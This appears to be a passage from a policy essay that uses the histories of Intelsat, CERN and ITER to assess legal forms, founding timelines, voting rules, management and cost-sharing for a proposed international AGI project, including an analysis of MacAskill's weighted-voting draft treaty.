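| EU legal vehicle | Property in its own name | Months, for the Commission's approval | Firmly, under EU law | EFAI, as planned |
| Memorandum of understanding | Nothing | Takes effect on signature | Usually as a political promise | F-35 partnership |

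A treaty body gives members the most protection against the host state. ITER's members negotiated a separate agreement on privileges and immunities alongside the main treaty, as the title of EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006) records. Such agreements usually bar the host's police and courts from entering the premises or seizing property without consent. Members of an AI project would want the same protection for its model weights, although immunity would not physically stop a determined host from taking them. But treaties are hard to change. The ITER treaty runs for an initial 35 years, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. That term suits a reactor but would span dozens of generations of AI models.

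A company is quicker to create than a treaty organization and can take private investors. European XFEL is a German limited company with shareholders from the member states, backed by a convention between governments. However, a company has to obey the law of the country where it is registered. If an AI project were an American company, the US government could use its export laws to stop it from sending model weights to the other owners.

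EFAI's founders want it to be an EDIC, which doesn't require a new treaty. At least three EU member states must apply, and the consortium gains legal personality when the Commission approves it. Countries outside the EU can take part, but the EU members must keep a majority of the votes. This rule suits EFAI but would be awkward for a partnership of bridge powers in which Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom expected equal standing.

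A memorandum works best when members need to own little together. The laboratories of the Human Genome Project only had to agree on who would sequence what and when to publish. A frontier training run, however, needs a large cluster and produces a single set of weights. Under a memorandum, one government or company would own both, and the others would depend on its goodwill.

Founders can also combine forms, as Intelsat's did in 1964. Governments signed one agreement, and each government or the telecommunications company it chose signed a second, commercial one. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), the signatories owned the satellites themselves, without an international organisation as the owner. They held them in "undivided shares", so each had a percentage of the whole system instead of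 particular satellites. An American company managed the system for all of them. This arrangement let the founders start before they had agreed on a permanent organisation.

### How Intelsat was founded

In the spring of 1961 the Soviet Union was winning the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could catch up. On 25 May, in the speech that promised a Moon landing, he also committed the United States to a global satellite network. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill tell this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

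Federal departments disagreed about who should own the network. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it expected legislation to take too long, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. Congress combined the two in the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, which created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a duty to build the system with other countries. Telephone companies bought half the shares and the public bought the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. The company was formed in February 1963, and its share sale in June 1964 raised about $196 million, according to COMSAT (1978).

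The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It had the technology, the money and the only suitable rockets outside the Soviet Union, and its allies had not pressed it to share. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that it chose to share mainly because it wanted to win over developing countries, and a system imposed on them would have made poor propaganda. It also needed some foreign cooperation, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end, which foreign governments had to build or permit, and because countries allocated radio frequencies by a vote in which each had an equal say. The government also wanted to forestall AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which planned its own network that would mostly have served rich countries.

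Within a month of the Act, American officials decided to keep the talks outside the United Nations because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delay there and that developing countries would demand one vote per state. They dealt with the Europeans instead, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Papers from 1964 in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* record that Comsat wanted to bargain with European countries one by one. The Europeans, 22 governments in a joint conference, replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans agreed, and probably benefited, since one negotiation with a bloc took less time than many separate ones would have.

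The United States deliberately delayed talks with the Soviet Union about joining Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them only in June 1964, once the deal with Europe was far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". At the June meeting, the Soviet delegates complained that countries joining after the first six months would have to accept whatever terms the existing members set. The Soviet Union stayed out and later started a rival network, Intersputnik. Intersputnik remained small, but a rival AI project with China's resources might become much larger.

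Intelsat's interim agreements opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and needed only two governments to take effect. Fifteen countries signed, and the agreements applied immediately to eleven of them, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was in orbit by April 1965 and carried commercial traffic from June. Much of that speed came from Comsat having ordered the satellite four months before anyone signed. The members had planned global coverage for late 1967 but achieved it in 1969.

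The United States gave up some control at once, and much more later, in exchange for speed. It kept a majority of the votes but needed some allied support for the most important decisions, and it promised to negotiate permanent terms on which every member would have a say. American officials understood this trade. A State Department paper of February 1964 advised using the country's bargaining power early, because it "may well be at its peak" while nobody else had the rockets or the satellites. The paper also predicted that the Europeans would ask for assurances about the final organisation in return for letting Comsat run the first one.

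Negotiations for the permanent agreements began in February 1969 and took more than two years. The text, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation (2021), established Intelsat as an organisation in its own right. When it came into force in February 1973, the United States lost its voting majority, and Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for creating separate regional networks, which the United States had wanted to forbid. A single global system may have made technical sense, but Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, traces the final arrangements to politics as well as technology.

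### How CERN and ITER were founded

CERN had no government like the American one driving it. After the war, physicists and diplomats who had met at the UN's commission on atomic energy began to discuss a shared laboratory, because no European country would pay for the most powerful accelerators by itself. The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first public proposal in December 1949. According to Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), governments were ready to spend money on atomic energy but wanted to keep it secret. The physicists therefore chose high-energy physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to attract funds but did not involve the secrets of uranium fission. AI has no boundary as clear, because a better training method improves both civilian and military models.

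Pierre Auger, the head of natural sciences at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, then took the unusual step of picking the experts himself rather than asking governments to appoint them. The experts worked out aims and costs before any formal negotiation. They proposed one accelerator to match the best in the world and a smaller, conventional one that could start sooner. They also proposed a provisional organisation that would spend 12 to 18 months on plans, on a budget of at most $250,000. Members would receive all its drawings free.

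Eleven governments signed up to the provisional organisation in February 1952, and within three months enough had ratified the agreement for work to begin. Kowarski attributes this speed to the small sum of money involved. The United Kingdom was undecided and took part as an observer, but by January 1953 a senior British official was helping to lead the discussion of the permanent convention and each country's contribution. The provisional council had by then chosen Geneva as the site, according to CERN's *1954*. Twelve states, including the United Kingdom, signed the convention in July 1953. It came into force in September 1954, after France and Germany ratified it (CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*).

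ITER began with two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov conceived the project, according to the American Physical Society's *The ITER Agreement*. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985, then took it to Japan and the European Community. The partners needed 17 years to agree on a final design and about four more to agree on a site (ITER's *10 years ago*, 2016). Canada, France, Spain and Japan each offered one. Europe settled on the French site and Canada withdrew, leaving France and Japan to compete until June 2005, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. By then, China and South Korea had joined the project.

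ITER's seven members signed the treaty in November 2006. China was the last to ratify it, and it took effect in October 2007 (CORDIS's *ITER agreement activated*). The wide membership explains only part of the delay. The members were also designing a machine that nobody had built before, and none expected to need fusion power soon. The quarrel over the site is more worrying for AI, because the host of a data centre could seize what is inside it. MacAskill would spread the data centres over the founding countries, with half the capacity in the United States. More than one country would then benefit from hosting, though the project would be somewhat less efficient.

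### Founding times and the pace of AI

The table shows the time from the first public proposal or commitment to the signing of the founding agreement, and from signing to the first working result. For Intelsat, the founding agreement is the interim one.

| Project | First proposal | Signature | Years from proposal to signature | First working result | Years from signature to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
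| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | 3.2 | Satellite in orbit, April 1965 | 0.6 |
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | 3.6 | Smaller accelerator running, 1957 | About 4 |
| ITER | November 1985 | November 2006 | 21 | None yet; research operation planned for 2034 | 20 so far |

Intelsat's starting date is a president's commitment, while CERN's is a physicist's suggestion. CERN's convention took about 19 months from December 1951, when governments first met to discuss it, and Intelsat took two years from the 1962 Act. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a small group of willing governments would need to reach an agreement if most of their plans were ready.

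Even two years is a long time in AI. In September 2024, Belfield expected governments to begin testing in earnest with GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude 4, which were then unreleased. By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had replaced those models with newer ones.

Costs rise during the talks as well. A group of governments that proposed a project in mid-2025 and moved as fast as Intelsat's founders would sign in the autumn of 2028. By then, the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion on the projections of Abecassis and colleagues, compared with $0.5 billion when the talks began. At CERN's pace, the group would sign in early 2029 and have its first result in 2033. A budget that ministers approved at the start of the talks would be far too small for the same ambition by the time they signed.

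A project that does not aim for the frontier can tolerate more delay, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls over time. But its founders would still do better to agree on a rule for revising the budget than on a design and a price, because a plan for a particular AI model would be out of date before parliaments had voted on it. CERN's planners, by contrast, could design an accelerator in 1952 and still want it five years later.

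### How far an interim agreement helps

Each of the three projects began work before its permanent treaty was in force. CERN's members set up a small planning body. ITER's members applied their treaty provisionally before ratification, and an interim council met straight after the signing ceremony, according to *Nations Sign Nuclear Fusion Reactor Pact* (2006). Intelsat's members went furthest, building and running most of a global network under temporary terms.

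Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that a multilateral AGI project could start quickly if a few allies signed an interim agreement first. The history supports this only if the leading country wants partners. In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they could not. They got a deal because the United States had already decided to share. The interim agreement saved time on the details, but it would not have persuaded a reluctant American government to negotiate. For ITER, provisional application saved the 11 months of ratification at the end of a 21-year process. The partners had spent most of those years disagreeing about the machine and its site.

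CERN managed without a leader because its interim stage was cheap and committed nobody to build anything. Bridge powers could likewise set up a provisional body with a few million euros to hire engineers, compare sites and draft a security plan while lawyers worked on the treaty, and hesitant governments could observe, as Britain did at CERN. That budget would not pay for training a frontier model, so the body would shorten the preparations but produce nothing for members to use.

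The other weakness of an interim agreement is that it postpones the hardest terms. Intelsat's members were supposed to have permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970, but missed the date by three years. The interim terms stayed in effect in the meantime, so the United States lost nothing by the delay. American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The allies could wait because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, as it did.

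The same bargain could turn out badly with AGI. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes first. If AGI gives its owner as much power as he fears, a leading country could make itself impossible to challenge before the deadline. Its allies would then be asking for their permanent rights when they had least to offer in return. Hadshar and MacAskill note that the United States may not want to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow, but an ally that also expects this should not accept a promise of later influence either.

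Founders could reduce the risk by giving the interim agreement an expiry date, after which the project could train no new models without a permanent agreement. They could also postpone terms that members can still revise after five years, such as a voting formula or a price. Rules about copies of the weights belong in the interim agreement, even if they delay it, because members cannot recall a copy that one of them made in the first year.

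### Where AI differs from satellites

Hadshar and MacAskill concede that satellites and AGI differ in several ways, including their military value, but do not think these differences rule out Intelsat as a model. Communications satellites mattered to armed forces, but AGI would matter far more, in everything from intelligence to weapons research. Even for satellites, military use nearly derailed the 1964 talks. The Pentagon wanted to reserve about half of Comsat's system for government use, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms. Armed forces ended up with their own satellites. The members of an AI project could not separate military from civilian use as easily, because both would rely on the same model weights. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest limiting the founders to countries that already share secrets, and hope that AI may one day help monitor military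 use.

Ownership also differs between satellites and AI. The American government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every American rocket that could put a satellite into orbit, so it could create Comsat by law and keep AT&T from building its own network. Private companies now own the leading AI models and almost all the chips. A government that wanted an Intelsat for AGI would have to buy those companies' cooperation or compel it, and either could take longer than the talks with allies. I think this threatens the timetable more than the military problem does, because choosing fewer founding members would not solve it.

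The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, when it needed their ground stations but not their technology. TSMC in Taiwan now makes the most advanced AI chips, and it needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands to do so. Hadshar and MacAskill expect this dependence to make a joint project more attractive to Washington, but also to slow the negotiations, since stronger partners hold out for better terms. They add that the dependence could end if the United States built up its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat's European members could sign temporary terms and wait because their bargaining position was improving. The position of chip-supplying countries may instead weaken over time, which gives them a reason to insist on permanent terms before they deliver the chips.

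## Dividing votes and giving someone the power to manage

A chip-supplying country that insists on permanent terms will want to know how much influence its vote gives it. But a vote protects a member only if managers carry out what the members decide. Founders therefore have to decide both who sets policy, such as the budget or the release of a model, and who runs the project from day to day. Each ITER member could block a council decision, but the project lacked direction because nobody had authority over the seven agencies that supplied its parts.

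### One state, one vote at CERN

Each member of CERN has one vote in its Council, however much it pays. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets a simple majority of the states voting decide ordinary matters. CERN's (2023) rules of procedure list the exceptions. Adopting the budget requires two thirds of the states voting. Approving a new research programme, setting a new scale of contributions or appointing a new director-general requires two thirds of all members, currently 17 of 25. Admitting a new member or amending the Convention requires all 25.

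When the required majority is a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If five states abstain on the budget, 14 of the other 20 can pass it, but if the same five abstain on a new accelerator, its supporters still need 17 votes.

Nine small countries could therefore stop a programme that the largest contributors wanted. Several CERN rules make this tolerable. Members can stay out of some programmes, and those that do neither pay for them nor vote on them. A member whose debts exceed two years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Council accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. On a few delicate matters, such as admitting an associate member, the Council seeks consensus, meaning general support with no state objecting.

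According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each member sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. An AI project could easily copy this. A minister's representative may know whether releasing a model would embarrass the government but be unable to judge the test results.

Equal votes suit a group in which no member could do the work alone. This is true of CERN and would be roughly true of a partnership of bridge powers. It would be very hard to persuade the United States to accept equal votes, because it has about three quarters of the world's AI compute and would have the same voting power as New Zealand.

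### Weighted votes at Intelsat

Each Intelsat member had a quota, based on its expected telephone traffic, that set its share of both the costs and the votes. The annex to the 1964 agreement, as the UK Foreign Office published it, gave the United States 61.0%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. In their history for Forethought, Hadshar and MacAskill put the American share at 60.1% and note that long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, inflated it.

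New members could together hold at most 17%, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.5%. Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority of votes, so the United States could decide them alone if enough allies attended to make a quorum.

A stricter rule applied to fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of service and Comsat's fee for managing the system. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. For satellite type, the budget, large contracts and launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within sixty days, as long as the decision served the first satellites or the planned global network.

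The table shows which allies could give the United States the votes it needed under the original quotas.

| Allies voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

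The allies had 39 votes in all and at first needed more than 26.5 to block an important decision. The European members together had 30.5, enough to block. Britain, France and West Germany, the three largest, had only 20.6 and needed help from smaller neighbours. After sixty days, blocking required more than 30.5 votes, so Canada, Australia and Japan together could join the United States to pass a decision over Europe's objections. Europe could therefore delay a satellite contract, but needed one of those three to stop it. For decisions on Comsat's fee and the price of service, the threshold stayed at 26.5, so the Europeans could block them indefinitely.

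The original European members' position weakened as Intelsat grew, because the required margin stayed at 12.5 points while the founders' quotas shrank. Once new members held about 4.4% of the votes, the original European members could no longer block an important decision if all the new members sided with the United States. A group that negotiates for a veto should therefore check that it will still have one after all members have joined.

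Hadshar and MacAskill report that Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, so Intelsat provides little evidence on how such voting rules work in a bitter dispute. The formula may still have mattered, since people who know how a vote would go often settle beforehand.

The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), changed the balance of votes when it took effect in 1973. Each member's votes on the board of governors followed its actual use of the satellites, up to a limit of 40%. Any votes above the limit went in equal shares to the other governors, which helped the smallest most. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

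With 40% of the vote, the United States could stop the other members from reaching two thirds. But it could not block a decision alone, because the rest of the board could use the alternative route unless at least three other governors sided with the United States. Intelsat used weighted votes for business decisions on the board, but each state had one vote in the assembly above it. The assembly mostly made recommendations, though it also voted on amendments to the agreement and confirmed the choice of chief executive.

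### MacAskill's rule under test

MacAskill adapts Intelsat's weighted voting for his proposed AGI project. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that obey the limit on training runs and do not attack members. The last 23% would be for sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

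How much the two-thirds vote restrains the United States depends on which shares count in the total. MacAskill does not specify how to treat unsold shares or shares held by companies. He is also unclear about the reserved 10%, because his rule allocates votes by equity and excludes only companies and individuals, yet he lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members have. The table compares the possibilities.

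| Shares that count in the total | Total | US share of votes | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' only | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders' and the reserved 10% | 77 | 68% | None |
| Founders' and the 23%, all bought by countries | 90 | 58% | 8 of the other 38 |
| All shares, with all 23% bought by countries | 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 |
| All shares, but only founders can vote so far | 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the other founders' 15 |

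On the first two readings, the United States could reach two thirds by itself until other countries bought enough shares. Sales to companies would not change this, because companies have no votes. To bring the American share below two thirds, countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points on sale if the reserved shares carry no votes, or just over one point if they do.

The last row shows the opposite problem. If unsold shares count toward the total but nobody can vote them, the founders together have 67 votes and need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of one percent of the shares could then block every major decision. The clause on unsold shares therefore determines whether the allies start with no power over the vote or with a veto each.

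The requirement that six of the nine founders agree is the more dependable restraint. The United States needs five partners, and any four founders can block it. The four members MacAskill chose for their part in the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could therefore stop a release that all five English-speaking founders wanted. But they could not force a release against American wishes, because nothing passes without the American 52%, either before or after all the shares have votes.

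However, MacAskill's draft treaty omits this restraint and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but a court or an arbitrator would apply the treaty's text. If only founders had votes at the start, the United States could choose the company that builds AGI, approve the release of a model and amend the treaty without any ally's support.

The nine founders would together hold 67% of the votes. The Five Eyes countries are five of them, one short of the six needed to impose a major decision on everyone else. One reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Forethought also posted the proposal, attributed the whole 67% to the Five Eyes and objected that they could impose such decisions. The reader is right about ordinary decisions, which the United States could take against every other country. If the nine founders stayed united, they could also outvote the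 rest of the world on anything. Even if a country such as China bought the whole 23% and had the votes of every country in the reserved 10%, it could not block them.

Intelsat's negotiators avoided the problem of the missing shares by setting the required support above the largest member's vote, so the United States always needed votes from other members, however many countries had joined. An AI treaty could require a third of the votes held by countries other than the lead partner. That is only slightly more than the 31% of other members' votes that the United States would need under MacAskill's rule once countries had bought all the shares, or the 32% it needed under Intelsat's original quotas.

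MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he assumes it would refuse anything less. It might still accept a real check on important decisions, since it accepted one in Intelsat when it could have built the satellites alone. But it did so then to win over developing countries, and an American government racing towards AGI may care less about that.

### A chief executive at CERN and a contractor at Intelsat

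CERN's Council appoints a director-general for a fixed term by a two-thirds majority of all its members, and can dismiss them by the same majority. The director-general is the laboratory's chief executive and legal representative, and attends Council meetings without a vote. The Convention forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. The Council decides which accelerator to build, and the director-general is then responsible for building it.

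This independence would be harder to protect in an AI project. Staff who handle model weights would probably need security clearances, which governments grant. A researcher who could lose access to the laboratory by displeasing officials at home is not fully independent, even if the treaty guarantees independence. The project could reduce the problem by having its own vetting office, with rights of appeal, but members would have to trust one another's checks.

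Intelsat began without a chief executive of its own and hired Comsat to manage the system. Comsat prepared the yearly programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, chose most contractors and operated the network. It was also the American signatory, so it cast the American 61% of the votes on proposals it had written.

The other members limited this conflict of interest through the terms of Comsat's appointment. Comsat had to consult the committee before inviting bids for any equipment contract likely to exceed $500,000, and needed its approval before signing one. Other members could nominate engineers to help assess designs. Comsat also had to give any representative on the committee the information they needed to do their job, so a single suspicious member could obtain it without first winning a vote.

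These terms are worth copying if an AI project hires a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, as MacAskill suggests. The company would know far more about its models than the governments paying for them, and might have its own reasons to release one early. Giving each member the right to see the test results would reduce that advantage. Requiring approval of large contracts would help less, because a company can alter a model's behaviour considerably with a small change to its training that costs almost nothing.

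The permanent agreement replaced Comsat gradually. Comsat continued as a contractor for six years, while a secretary general handled the work outside its contract. The secretary general could observe Comsat's major negotiations but could not supervise the company. A director-general was to take charge by the end of 1976 and had to contract out as much technical work as was practical, even after Comsat's contract ended. The long handover gave Intelsat time to hire people who understood the system. If an AI project dismissed its contractor as soon as its treaty took effect, it might have the model weights but no staff who knew how to train the next model.

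### ITER's managers without budgets

ITER's director-general has much less control over the work than CERN's. Members supply most of the reactor as finished components through seven domestic agencies, each of which has its own budget and places its own contracts. The central ITER Organization, which had 565 employees in 2014, has to make the parts fit together.

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, shows how this weakened the managers. *Pull together for fusion* describes a plan for Europe to make seven of its nine sections and South Korea two, using different manufacturing methods and tolerances. A change to one component affected others, and each change set off long exchanges between the central organisation, the members and their suppliers. These had already cost tens of millions of euros. A manager who held the whole budget could have chosen one design and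 told both contractors to follow it.

The ITER treaty requires an outside review of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 review. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that his team wrote that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The team found the leadership weak and lacking in urgency, and criticised the central staff for not treating the agencies' success as necessary to their own.

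The team also blamed the members. According to Science (2014), it found that political considerations often swayed the council and that acting only by unanimity had done devastating harm to cost and schedule. Day-to-day management was top-heavy, partly because the nationalities of senior managers and staff had to match the members' shares of the funding. Robert Iotti, who chaired the council, agreed, saying, "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties."

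Japan received the right to fill the post of director-general first as consolation for losing the reactor site to Europe, and the members later extended that right. The second director-general, Osamu Motojima, told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people. Iotti replied that Motojima had the power but did not always resist political pressure. In December 2013 Motojima asked the council for more authority and called for "Centralization of Construction Management".

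The review made 11 recommendations, including appointing a new director-general, cutting the number of senior managers by at least half, and cooperating more closely with the agencies. Fusion Power Associates, an American fusion group, adds a realistic schedule, stronger systems engineering and a simpler bureaucracy to the list.

At an extraordinary meeting in February 2014, the council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014). A review in 2011 had raised many of the same problems with less effect. This time the council was also under pressure from the US Congress, where a senator was threatening to cut $150 million of funding. In March 2015 the council appointed Bernard Bigot as director-general and endorsed his action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Bigot brought the heads of the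 agencies onto a joint executive board, formed teams that mixed their staff with his own, and gained a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

The reforms gave ITER's director-general some money and a regular way to settle disputes, but the agencies continued to supply the parts. An AI project could repeat the problems ITER had before the reforms if each member contributed time on a national supercomputer but kept control of the machine. The manager would then have to ask several computing centres for permission before moving a training run or replacing faulty chips. Members that contribute computing time should also give the manager the right to schedule it.

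### Decisions that need a rule before training starts

The manager can make most research choices, and most budget questions can wait for a meeting. Decisions about halting a training run, releasing a model or choosing its values are less suited to either approach, because members may disagree sharply and have little time to decide.

Belfield suggests that national regulators could require developers to submit a risk assessment before a large training run, halt runs that break the standards, and allow a model into use only after independent tests. In a joint project, the governments judging the tests would also own the model and want a return on it, so the testers should report directly to all members and not through the manager.

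The project has to be able to stop a run quickly. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include this, so a simple majority, meaning the United States, would decide. It would be safer to let the director-general or a few members order a short pause, and to require a vote to resume. The pause needs a time limit, or a member could use it to extract concessions. Intelsat's sixty days would be too long. Leaving the 11,400 chips in EFAI's planned allocation idle for that time would waste about 16 million GPU hours, worth some $33 million at $2 an hour. A week or two might be enough for testers to examine a specific warning, and extending the pause would require a larger majority.

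The voting rule for releasing a model should depend on whether members can reverse the release. The project can withdraw a model it offers over a network if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall published weights. A two-thirds vote may be adequate for a network service, while publication should need broader agreement. Founders should also avoid copying Intelsat's falling threshold for release votes, because a lead partner that wanted to publish could wait for the threshold to drop.

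The rule for deciding a model's values has to cover both the written principles and how they are applied in training. MacAskill would require a supermajority for constraints on the "model spec", the document that describes how a model should behave, and wants those constraints to rule out loyalty to any one country or person. But the people who train the model turn that document into thousands of examples and rewards. Two teams could follow the same sentence about respecting national laws and produce models that respond differently to a government's request for surveillance. Members should approve the main principles, and independent testers should check the trained model against them before each release.

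Someone must also decide which rule applies when the manager calls a change technical and a member calls it a change of values. On Intelsat's board, the chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors voting, each with one vote, could overrule the decision. An AI project could use the same method, provided the chairman did not work for the company training the model.

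## Splitting the bill

Members that have agreed how to vote on a budget must also agree on who pays for it. Earlier projects have tied contributions to national income, charged the host extra, billed members for what they use, accepted equipment in exchange for access, and offered different levels of influence at different prices. A country that would join under one of these rules might refuse under another.

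To compare ways of splitting the bill, suppose that Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland run an AI project in France that costs €10 billion a year. Equal shares of €2 billion each would be simple, but Poland's income is about a sixth of Germany's by the measure CERN uses.

### Paying by national income

CERN's Convention bases contributions on members' net national income, averaged over the latest three years for which statistics are available. Net national income is what a country's residents earn, less the wear on its buildings and machines. CERN also subtracts indirect taxes such as VAT and adds back subsidies.

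CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) shows the calculation. CERN took each country's income for 2007, 2008 and 2009, multiplied the three figures by −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6, and added the results. These weights fit a straight line to the three years and extend it to 2011, the year of the budget. Germany's income was €1,838 billion, €1,871 billion and €1,792 billion, so the line gave €1,765 billion for 2011. CERN converted that into 2,358 billion Swiss francs at the average exchange rate for July to October 2010. The total for all members was 12,128 billion francs, so Germany's share was 19.4%.

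CERN's Council revised the method in December 2025. On CERN's published 2026 scale, Germany pays 20.4% of the 1,232 million franc total, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Poland 3.3%. These five shares add up to 61.4%. Dividing each share by 61.4% gives that country's share of the €10 billion project, so Germany would pay €3.33 billion and Poland €0.54 billion.

The Convention lets the Council depart from the formula by capping any one member's share or by reducing the bill of a member whose income per person is low. Countries that join late make a special contribution towards equipment the others have already bought, and the others' bills fall by the same amount.

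An income formula benefits poorer members most, since they pay less for the same laboratory. It works at CERN partly because nobody keeps the results for themselves. In an AI project, Germany would pay six times as much as Poland for the same model weights, and its finance ministry would probably question the difference. The formula also doesn't stop countries outside the project from free riding, or benefiting without paying. For example, any country can use CERN's findings because CERN publishes them.

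Exchange rates also cause trouble, but CERN's formula limits it when one member's currency falls. Had the pound been 10% weaker when CERN calculated the 2011 scale, Britain's share would have fallen from 15.0% to 13.7%, and its bill in pounds would have risen by only about 1.5%. The formula gives no such protection if the Swiss franc rises against every other currency, because the shares hardly change while bills in those currencies go up.

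Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which pays the country's CERN subscription, has had to absorb such costs. Its core budget is flat from 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI's *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects*. Physics World's *UK physics leaders express deep concern over funding cuts* listed exchange rates among the pressures that had added more than £50 million a year to its costs. The council will still pay its international subscriptions in full, even as they rise by 19%, but will cut the budget of its national laboratories by 58% (the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Significant cuts following STFC prioritisation*). It also withdrew support from a British-led upgrade to a CERN experiment. A binding subscription protects the joint project, but in a bad year it does so at the expense of the national research a member needs to make use of that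 project.

### Charging the host more and accepting components

ITER's founders divided the construction cost without regard to national income. The European Union, as host, pays 45.46%, and the six other members pay 9.09% each (ITER Organization, *2024 Financial Report*, 2025). In return, Europe gets the site, with its jobs and building contracts. Equal shares also favor the larger economies among the other members, since the United States owes the same share as India.

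With the same ratio, the largest contributor pays a larger share in a smaller group. If France paid five times as much as each of its four partners, it would owe five ninths of the €10 billion, or €5.56 billion, and the others would owe €1.11 billion each.

Members planned to pay for ITER mostly in kind. ITER Organization's *ITER Members* puts components at nine tenths of the contributions. According to ITER Organization's *FAQs*, the members accepted the extra complexity of this arrangement because a country that builds magnets for ITER spends the money at home and prepares its own industry for later fusion power plants. Another advantage is that a member still owes the same magnet if a currency falls, as Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* points out.

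ITER uses its own currency to compare contributions as different as a Japanese magnet and a French building. One ITER unit of account equalled $1,000 in January 1989. ITER adjusts the unit every year for European consumer prices, and in 2024 it was worth €2,082. Each component has an agreed value in these units. ITER credits that value to the member supplying the component as it accepts the finished stages of the work, however much the member has spent.

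The credit a member receives for components can be far below their cost. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts American spending on the project from 2007 to 2023 at $2.9 billion in 2023 dollars. Figures from ITER Organization (2025) imply that by the end of 2023 the organization had received about €520 million in cash from the United States and had credited the country with components worth about €205 million at that year's rate. Research and unfinished hardware explain part of the gap, but the agreed values are still a poor guide to what members spend. Adding them up does not give the price of the reactor either. ITER Organization explains that the same credit costs more to earn in some countries than in others.

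This arrangement protects the other members from cost overruns. In 2005 Congress made it a condition of joining ITER that the United States would not pay for overruns on components made elsewhere. If a Korean component costs twice as much as planned, South Korea pays the difference, so it has a good reason to control the cost. But it has less reason to deliver on time, because the central organisation pays its staff and assembly contractors while they wait for the component.

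A member also cannot avoid the cost of an expensive task by handing it back. When ITER takes over work from a member, the member owes the difference between the expected cost and the credit. For example, a credit of 10,000 units for a component would have been worth €20.8 million in 2024. If ITER expected to pay €50 million for the component, the member would owe the remaining €29.2 million in cash.

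Cash has mattered more than one would expect from the nine-tenths figure. By the end of 2024, ITER had received €5.35 billion in cash and credited members with components worth about €3.8 billion at that year's rate. Members still have more to deliver, and the low values agreed for components reduce the credited total. Even so, a central organisation spends a lot on putting the parts together, which matters to any founder who expects to pay almost everything in kind.

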